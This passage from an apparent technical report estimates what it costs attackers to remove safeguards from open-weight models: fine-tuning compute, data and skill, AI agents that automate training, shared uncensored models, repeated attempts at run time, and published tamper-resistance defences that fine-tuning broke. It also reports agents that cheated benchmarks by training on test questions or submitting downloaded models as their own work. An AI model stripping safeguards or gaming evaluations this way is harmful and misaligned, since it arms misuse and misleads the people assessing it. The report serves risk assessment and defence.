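Large models also need a lot of memory, which a FLOP count does not measure. A common way of fine-tuning all the weights takes about 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the weight, the calculated adjustment and a running record of earlier adjustments. Mixture-of-experts models need this memory for all their parameters, because every expert has to be in memory even if most are idle. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The table applies the 16-byte figure to three models, using the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory and leaving out the extra memory needed for the text being processed.

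| Model | FLOP for 305 million tokens | Memory | Fewest H200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10^19 | 110 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.9 × 10^19 | 1,870 GB | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 16,000 GB | 114 |

Renting 114 H200s costs about $780 an hour at the late November price. If they ran at 10% of peak, the Kimi K2 job would finish in about an hour and a half and cost a little over $1,100, which is still cheap. Finding 114 connected chips and someone who can make them train one model together is harder than paying for them. Every hour of debugging also adds another $780.

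### Adapters and rented training

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) remove most of this memory requirement. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A typical block of weights in the *Deep Ignorance* model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. LoRA adds to this grid the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096. If r is 16, the two thin grids together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original.

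Only the adapter needs the extra training records. The frozen weights take two bytes each, so gpt-oss-120b needs about 234 gigabytes plus a little for the adapter, and fits on two H200s instead of 14. With the frozen weights compressed to half a byte each, it fits on one. Compute falls by much less, from about 6ND to about 4ND, because each token still has to go forward through the whole model and the error signal still has to come back through it.

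It is less clear how much attacking power the modifier gives up. O'Brien and colleagues did two runs with LoRA and two that trained all the weights, but their plots show the average of the four. An adapter has less room for new material, so it is probably a better substitute for full training when unlocking something the model already knows than when teaching it a new field.

Instead of renting chips, modifiers can pay a company by the token to fine-tune an open-weight model on the company's own hardware. Thinking Machines runs one such service, Tinker, which trains adapters. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, 305 million tokens would cost $610. That is several times the cost of renting the chips, but the customer doesn't need to know how to run a cluster, even for a model with a trillion parameters.

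A company that does the training can inspect the customer's data and close the account, but nobody can do this to a person who trains the model on two rented GPUs. Casper and colleagues include monitoring of fine-tuning services among the general tools for managing AI risk. They note that several of the tampering studies they cite used such services, so this monitoring has not been a reliable barrier.

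## Data and expertise, and who supplies them

A modifier who can rent two chips for an afternoon still needs training data and enough skill to tell whether the training worked. Both are harder to buy reliably than GPU hours. There is no standard price for a dataset on an obscure hazard, and specialists hired to write one will have a good idea of what the project is.

### When data is the bottleneck

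Domain data matters when a model never learned the material, but hardly matters when the model has learned it and refuses to discuss it. OpenAI, for example, needed no new biology data to remove the refusals from gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues see a similar divide among defences, where leaving a whole scientific field out of the training data seems to give lasting protection but leaving out examples of toxic behaviour does not.

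Even then, the missing data may be free. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained some without viral proteins and later fine-tuned them on the missing sequences, which were public. The largest model regained nearly all of its lost performance with at most about $80 of H100 time.

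Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $50, treating the reported 17 hours as the total for all four runs. But they add that the estimate assumes a suitable dataset is readily available, which it may not be, and that some actors may not yet be able to fine-tune a language model.

Documents that a developer filtered out are a middle case. The developer can use them in its own tests, but an outsider has to find them, which may be cheap if they came from the public web. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter behind *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the compute of the training run that followed, so for a $47,000 run it cost under $470. The filter also removed many harmless documents, so anyone who recovered everything it removed would have a diluted dataset. Recovering the documents could still be worthwhile because, according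 to OpenAI, many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning.

An attacker could easily spend more on biologists than on computing, because data that nobody has published is expensive to make. Experts submitted more than 100 lab protocols for TroubleshootingBench, and only 52 passed OpenAI's quality checks. OpenAI used these only for testing, but training data of the same kind would presumably cost about as much. If each protocol took an expert four hours at $150 an hour, and the checks rejected half, each usable protocol would cost $1,200 and a thousand would cost $1.2 million.

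A dataset like this is partly stored expertise. OpenAI argued that its test helps to estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain, because a novice probably could not have assembled some of the biology data. That is reasonable for a novice working alone, but it stops being true once a skilled person publishes the dataset or the trained model, because the novice then benefits from expertise they lack.

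Stronger models can replace some of the experts. OpenAI had o3 plant errors in protocols from the internet, so biologists didn't have to write each example. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap to an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field. More data and stronger source models increased the gain. A modifier's data can therefore improve after an open model's release because another company has put out a better model.

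Most of gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity came from poor handling of long tasks, so a shortage of data does not seem to have held it back. Hacking competitions publish their challenges, and a program can check the answers. Data could still limit a more capable model, since realistic examples of unknown software flaws are much harder to collect than competition puzzles.

### Machine-learning skill and domain skill

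A dangerous modification may need expertise in both machine learning and the relevant domain, and few people have both. Machine-learning skill is needed to finish a training run without wrecking the model, which includes choosing a method, working out why the score has stopped rising, and making many chips work together. Domain skill is needed to decide what to teach the model, to tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one, and later to use the answers.

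OpenAI's biology test drew on both. The researchers knew to target protocol debugging because they could compare the model's scores with those of human experts. Without those scores, programmers might have kept improving the long written answers instead. Biologists working without programmers would have known what was wrong but might not have been able to train the model to do better.

Machine-learning skill is easier to replace, because it is much the same in every field and people can package it as software. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of publicly shared models with their safeguards removed, documents an example. Removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of the network's internals until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command. In the previous 22 months, people had published about 89 newly modified models a month on Hugging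 Face. In the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of publishers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026, and other methods accounted for roughly 155 a month, which is also more than before. But about a fifth of the models carry no sign of how their makers modified them, so the tool's true share could be higher.

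No such tool can confirm that a lab protocol would work. The nearest substitute for a domain expert is a stronger AI model, but someone who could get unrestricted help from one would have little reason to modify a weaker model.

### Agents that do the training

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, can now do much of the engineering. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it. Each agent got a base model (one that has only been through pretraining), a test on which to improve the model's score, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no training data, starter code or human help. The benchmark has four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests in areas such as mathematics, coding, science and tool use. The overall score is a weighted average of the results.

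*TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, reports results for newer agents.

| Who trained the models | Reported in | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (base models as they are) | March 2026 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K3 | November 2026 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | November 2026 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with *TrainExplorer*'s scaffolding | November 2026 | 39.0 |
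| The models' own developers | March 2026 | 51.1 |

In March, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' own versions, and in November, 72%. Rank and colleagues got 18.1 from the untrained base models just by showing them a few worked examples, which makes the March result less impressive. The November scores are well above that. They don't include OpenAI's Astra, so the best available agent may do better.

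The top score came from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running in the *TrainExplorer* system. In that system, separate agents propose a change, carry it out and judge its effect, and they can consult notes on more than 300 research papers. GLM-5.2 scored about seven points higher there than in an ordinary coding tool. Open weights matter for the attacker budget because a modifier can run the agent privately and no company can close the account. Other researchers are trying to build the skill into the models themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks for this.

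The averages may understate the risk, since someone modifying a model for one dangerous skill does not need it to be good at everything. In Rank and colleagues' study, an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the tool-use test, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent had an advantage because Google was building a general assistant, but most people trying to make a model dangerous would have the same advantage.

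Each of these attempts cost up to $30 for the GPU. Rank and colleagues put the model fees for Claude Opus 4.6 at $600 to $750, apparently for all 28 combinations of base model and test, or at most $27 each. Paying an engineer for ten hours would cost several times as much as the GPU and model fees for one attempt.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with experienced people. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to behave better in ten respects, such as being less deceptive or harder to trick. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, and they trained with each method for about 30 minutes on one H200. The researchers asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight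 hours each.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and humans' results as directly comparable, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also somewhat inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

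Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and the 150 training runs would take 75 H200 hours, or about $520 at the late November price. A modifier could therefore search through 150 methods for roughly $1,500, plus the cost of scoring the results, while a proposal that took one person eight hours to write would cost $1,200 and include no experiments.

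These agents were making models safer, but much of the engineering would be the same for a harmful goal. The method also worked beyond very small models. In a separate experiment, teams of 12 agents spent a week on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten problems together. These results don't show that an agent could manage the more than one hundred connected chips needed to fully retrain a model like Kimi K2.

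The agents also depended on people to define success. Chen and colleagues chose and checked the benchmarks on which the agents then raised the scores. A modifier can score hacking exercises automatically, so agents could replace most of the human skill needed for hacking. In biology, a detailed, confident answer can be wrong, and finding the error may take a specialist or a laboratory, so the modifier would still need skill in biology even if agents did all the programming.

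Someone without that skill could also fail to notice when an agent cheats. Rank and colleagues caught agents training models on the test questions, which raises the score without making the model better at the task. Other agents downloaded a version that the developer had already trained and submitted it as their own work. That breaks the rules of a benchmark, but the downloaded version would suit a real modifier. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, with monitors in place that a novice would probably not have.

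A developer can no longer assume that a modifier needs training in machine learning to fine-tune a model. It would be safer to assume that every modifier has the help of the best open-weight agent available by date T, and to state separately how much domain skill the modifier has.

### Sharing the result

Agents reduce the effort needed to modify a model, and sharing the modified model spares everyone else most of that effort. 10a Labs found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They were 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 repackaged copies (most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers), 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets. If people kept publishing 338 originals a month, there would be about 6,500 by early December 2026.

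Other counts differ because they define the category differently. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of 2025, Casper gave a figure of about 7,000 from a simple keyword search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The most downloaded, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, but that is the developer's original release, so this count seems to include models that never had safeguards to remove. The 10a Labs count is also imperfect, because it relied on GPT-5 to classify the repositories without human checks. It also left out other sharing sites, such as China's ModelScope.

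Most of these models were cheap to modify. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found involve models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the survey covers the removal of refusals, which takes little compute. The counts are good evidence that people share the models they modify, but they don't reliably indicate how often anyone publishes a modification that cost $1 million.

Taking down the original modified model does little once others have copied it. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and only 24% of the people who modified models also repackaged them. One of those three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its work persist elsewhere.

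The survey also suggests that convenience matters more to users than supply. New applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the one-command removal tool appeared, around the time a popular program for running models at home made the downloads easy to use. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious.

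Suppose that one group spends $1 million modifying a model and publishes the result, and that 1,000 people use it, including the group itself. If C is the cost of the modification, N the number of users and d what each pays to download and run the model, then

average cost per user = C/N + d.

If C is $1 million and N is 1,000, the first term is $1,000. In practice, the group pays the whole $1 million, and the other 999 users each pay only d, which might be $3 for an hour on a rented H100.

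Suppose the developer had tested the model against a $10,000 attacker because hardly any users could afford more. None of the 999 downloaders could afford more, but they would all still have the dangerous version. In the notation of the full claim, publishing the $1 million modification puts it in M(B, T) for any B of $3 or more, so the inability claim fails at almost every budget.

Even a small chance of publication can matter more than private use. If the group has a 1% chance of publishing and publication would bring 1,000 users, the expected number of extra users is about ten. A developer who considers only the group's own use would miss most of the expected users.

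A state weapons programme might spend far more than $1 million, but it would have good reasons to keep the result secret, as would a criminal group that wants an advantage over its rivals. The party with the most money is therefore not always the one to worry about here. A developer who wants to claim that the model is safe against a state has to set a separate attacker budget for the state's own use of the model.

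Well-meaning modifiers are more likely than attackers to publish, because companies want customers, academics want others to build on their work, and hobbyists want recognition. Well-meaning modifiers can also hire biologists and security experts openly, and they may own laboratory data that an attacker could not get. One example is the biology start-up that METR described as outside OpenAI's threat model.

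A well-meaning company will probably get less dangerous capability for its money than an attacker would, because it isn't aiming for any. Ten million dollars of training in general biology might add less risk than one million aimed at a particular weapon. But others can build on the company's work. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, in different countries. A company could train a model on biology and leave its refusals in place, a hobbyist could remove the refusals for a few dollars, and a third person could compress the result to run on a laptop. None of them would need to intend harm, or even know about the others.

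The budget in an inability claim should therefore cover the resources of the best-resourced party likely to share its work, whether or not it means well, plus the cheap steps others would take afterwards. For a model that is good at biology, this might mean a company with $5 million for compute, ten biologists and its own unpublished lab results, followed by a hobbyist with a free tool.

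## Tools, scaffolding and computing spent at run time

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and spend money on running the model instead. A budget that counts only training misses an attacker who pays for 400 attempts at a problem or gives the model a debugger. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute used to improve a system before an attack from compute used during it, and say risk assessments should cover both.

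### Gains expressed as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made what appears to be the first systematic attempt to put such gains on a single scale. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a higher score once it has a web browser, and a model without a browser would need training compute C′ to reach that score. Then

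compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the browser helped as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other papers rather than running experiments. One of those papers covered Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was over 20.

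| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser | Over 13 | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one dataset, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Helper agents | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
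| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |

If a developer believes its model would need ten times the training compute to become dangerous, an addition equivalent to 20 times the training compute in the dangerous domain exceeds that margin. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered hazardous.

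The figures are rough, and most are lower bounds on particular benchmarks. A calculator that matches the gain from 20 times the compute in arithmetic may give no gain in biology. A follow-up analysis, *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, reports problems with the measure and concludes that there is too little data for good forecasts. The models tested are also old. Developers now train models to use tools before release, so a newly released model already has some of these gains.

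### Search, software and helper agents

Search is most useful to a model that lacks facts. It helped gpt-oss in biology but hardly in hacking, and it can supply material that the developer filtered out of the training data. A terminal lets the model run code, read the error message and try again. Specialist software can help further. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) cites an earlier hacking agent, EnIGMA, that benefited substantially from an interactive debugger.

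Long tasks need scaffolding that manages the model's memory, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Wei and colleagues' agent had no good way to discard old text, and on longer runs it often got stuck repeating the same command. Newer scaffolds replace the earlier steps with a summary. Others divide the work among several copies of the model, which costs more.

The modifier can have the model improve its own instructions and scaffold. Wei and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 36 challenges from a high-school hacking contest. They let it make more attempts, work for longer, rewrite its instructions after a failure, redesign its scaffold, and train on 33 of its own successes, all without help from people or stronger models. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Using eight H100 hours, costing less than $36, it raised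 the success rate by more than 40%, from 58% to above 81%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, though, because the baseline allowed one attempt, while the improved figure counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

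1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty.

Success rates averaged over many tasks rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark 10% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time. From its average success rate of about 5%, the formula predicts that it will solve 79% of the tasks within thirty attempts. The true figure is 48%, because the model solves nearly all of the easier half and almost none of the harder half. A thousand attempts raise it only to 55%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. Each problem followed the formula, and a small number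 of very hard ones made the average rise more slowly.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated attempts helped greatly in some cases and not at all in others. An open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. At 0.72 cents an attempt, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per bug. But the small Pythia models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

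An evaluator who makes only a few attempts can't tell a very hard task from an impossible one. After twelve straight failures on a task, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at that rate.

OpenAI estimates that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. The estimate comes from an adjusted formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where an α below 1 accounts for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth ten independent ones. OpenAI calls the estimate naive, and the caption of the accompanying chart gives "hundreds" of attempts for a target of 50%, so 367 is not a precise number. The formula also assumes that the share of challenges solved would eventually reach 100%. If gpt-oss can never solve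 some of them, the true number of attempts is higher, and 75% may be out of reach.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for an attacker. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash, a newer open-weight model, cost about 42 cents on average per attempt at a hacking challenge, so 367 attempts would cost about $150.

### Where retries work

OpenAI thinks a well-resourced attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts when working offline, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. Nobody else sees the failures, and the attacker can restart from the same point each time. On a live system, failures can lock accounts, get the attacker's address blocked or alert the defenders, so OpenAI expects that needing so many attempts would deter anyone who wants to stay hidden.

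The risk of getting caught limits how much an attacker gains from retrying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise lets them try again. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is at most p/(p + d), however many attempts the attacker makes. With p at 1% and d at 10%, that is about 9%. With the same p, an attacker working offline with no risk of getting caught would have a 97% chance of at least one success in 367 independent attempts.

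This protection is weaker if the attacker can copy the target. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who study a system, build a replica and practise on it before making a single real attempt, so the many attempts happen offline.

Retries also require a way to recognize success, which is easy in hacking and hard in biology. Taking the most common answer can substitute for checking, but it soon stops helping. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of mathematics problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. With the same increase in attempts, voting or letting another model choose raised the share of correct final answers only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Voting among copies of gpt-oss did not help in biology. A modifier in biology may have to test each candidate answer in a laboratory, which costs far more than generating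 it.

### Pairing an open model with a closed one

An attacker can use a stronger closed model to supply a skill that an open model lacks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on writing programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, refused, and the open-weight Llama 2 70B complied but succeeded only about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, because Claude handled difficult parts of the task that were harmless in themselves and so didn't break its rules.

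The benefit of adding Claude 3 Opus depends on what the open model can already do. Mistral 7B succeeded about 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, a smaller gain than Llama's. Success rates generally rose when Jones and colleagues replaced either model with a better one. Claude wrote the exercises and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the increase.

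Testing only the released model can therefore miss a danger that an inability claim needs to rule out. OpenAI scored a version of o3 that does not refuse, partly to represent what someone could get from a closed model by splitting up a harmful request. But it did not test o3 and gpt-oss working together, and it lists combinations with other models among the methods that might have raised its scores.

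When an attacker pairs an open-weight model with outside help, it is harder to tell how much the model contributed to the attack's success. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments for this reason. A developer could replace the new model with an older open-weight one and compare the results. If the older model does equally well with the same help, the release has added little to what attackers could already do.

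### Recent measurements

Several 2026 studies kept the model fixed and increased the computing used at run time. Kassianik and colleagues tested DeepSeek v4 Flash on 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and on defensive work, investigating past intrusions from a company's records. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested closed models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a leading model can complete at least 80% of the time.

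| Task | Models | Spending limit per attempt | Change in result | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges | DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 to $2.10 | 76.1% to 86.4% | Kassianik and colleagues |
| Investigating intrusions | DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 to $4.20 | 73.0% to 73.9% | Kassianik and colleagues |
| Expert-level exam questions | Six closed models | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | Up 11.9 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
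| Advanced mathematics | Six closed models | 1 to 10 million tokens | Up 11.7 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Medical conversations | Six closed models | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | Up 0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Length of hacking task | Leading closed models | 2.5 to 50 million tokens | About 2 hours to 14 hours | AISI |

The hacking result for DeepSeek v4 Flash is the most relevant here because anyone can download the model. With a limit of $2.10 per attempt, it scored higher than the closed Claude Opus 4.8 at the same limit (76.2%) but lower than GPT-5.5 (94.1%). It never refused, while the newer Claude Fable 5 refused every time.

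Large token budgets are cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the average price, $1 million would pay for 100,000 runs.

More computing at run time does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but did hardly any better with a substantially larger token budget. AISI finds the largest gains where a model can check its own work, as in coding and hacking. The exam questions are a partial exception to this pattern, but McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as correct if any of its answers was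 right, so someone who doesn't know the right answer would gain less.

### Writing run-time spending into the budget

A developer should state how much each attempt may cost, how many attempts the modifier gets, and which tools the model has. For example, the claim might cover a modifier who spends up to $10 per attempt at December 2026 prices and makes 400 attempts at each target, for a total of up to $4,000 per target. This modifier also has a browser, a terminal, standard security software and a paid account with a leading closed model, and practises on a resettable copy of the target.

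A safety claim needs to specify how run-time computing is divided among attempts, as well as the total, because one long attempt and ten short ones can give different results for the same total. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on the exam questions, but only from 63% to 65% on the mathematics. Three of the newest models scored lower on the mathematics when the tokens were split.

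A safety claim should also state what each tool costs and how often the model may use it, as Kassianik and colleagues do. Buying the ownership history of one web domain cost $1.29, about three times the average cost of a DeepSeek v4 Flash attempt at a hacking challenge.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the limit by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. As the limit rises, this cost falls at first, then increases once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have no hope of succeeding. The limit that minimizes this cost is sensible for someone who wants value for money, but it can be too low for a safety claim. Based on Kassianik and colleagues' totals, each success cost about 34 cents with the $0.80 limit and 48 cents with the $2.10 limit, but more challenges were solved with the higher limit. Wei and colleagues' advice suits a safety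 claim better. They recommend raising the number and length of attempts until the results stop improving, and publishing the evidence that they have stopped. If the developer runs out of money first, the claim should go no higher than the spending the developer tested.

Each user of a shared fine-tuned model still has to pay for their own attempts. With the example budget of $4,000 each, a thousand users attacking different targets would spend up to $4 million in total. But if they all want to exploit the same flaw in a widely used program, one person can spend the $4,000 to find it, then publish the method.

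## What budgets published defences have withstood

Before releasing a model, developers can try to make dangerous modifications harder. Tamper resistance is how much modification a safeguard survives before the unwanted behaviour returns. Most published defences add a round of training after pretraining. Others change pretraining, usually by leaving out dangerous material, and these have generally withstood more modification. No published test of either kind of defence reports spending anywhere near $1 million on the attack.

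### Defences added after pretraining

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen recent defences and found two strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make the training wreck its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

The best-known example of the first strategy is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They repeatedly simulated fine-tuning attacks on the model and adjusted its weights so that the attacks would fail. They assumed an attacker with enough compute for about 500 steps, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps in tests with up to 26 attacks. They later raised the claim to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks. RepNoise (Rosati and others, 2024) scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful requests. After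 its developers fine-tuned the defended model on up to 10,000 harmful examples, it still refused over 90% of harmful test questions.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests on the models the developers had released. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, reshuffling them for each of five runs. At two of the three settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

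TAR did no better. The defended model scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the defence. These attacks took 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number TAR was supposed to withstand.

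The original figures were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so the developers had reported real results. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best model. TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Such an average can obscure the result of the most successful attack, but an inability claim depends on that attack.

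Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored much of what the two defences had suppressed, and for RepNoise 100 harmless examples were enough. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information had never left the model. It also means that the attacker may not need hazardous data, which would otherwise be one of the larger parts of the attacker's budget. The later version of TAR also made the model oversensitive to harmless biology questions and worse at a range of other tasks.

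Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to a clearly described attacker, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Most claims about tamper resistance leave out the attacker's expertise, tools and time.

Casper and colleagues find a similar gap across the field. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers find that even the best of these defences last only several hundred steps. The difference between steps and examples may explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise with no more examples than its developers had used. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

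Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against prolonged harmful training. They applied each defence to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, or 3,375 steps. They used three settings for each combination, giving 72 runs on defended models. In all 72, the model ended more harmful than it was at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1 at the most aggressive setting, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

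The VAA defence kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 under attack. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 42.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much ability. On Qwen3, the attack on VAA succeeded only in part: it made the model more harmful but also cut its general score from 45.5% to 25.5%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, so repeated runs of the kind that broke RepNoise might have done better against VAA.

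*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models resist tampering, covers 21 models and nine attacks, and finds that current defences added after pretraining are largely unsuccessful. Two other studies, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), find that defences built against fine-tuning can fail against easier changes that need no training.

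### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They compiled 6,178 technical terms from research papers related to biological threats and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents (about 35 million) in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. In a weaker version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final phase and let the harmless ones through, so the filter removed only 5% there.

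The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, after removing 405 questions, about a third of the test, that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35%. In a harder format that didn't show the answer options together, the scores were 36% and 24%, compared with 25% for guessing. The average score on general tests hardly changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

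O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the same papers they had used to design the filter, including some that were sources for the WMDP-Bio questions. A real attacker would rarely have data that matched the goal so closely. Even so, the filtered models substantially resisted the attack through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which the researchers estimated was more than ten times what existing post-training defences could withstand.

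One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, but left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged. Filtering was the most resistant defence in every tampering test except an attack on the model's internal activations. That attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not in the harder format.

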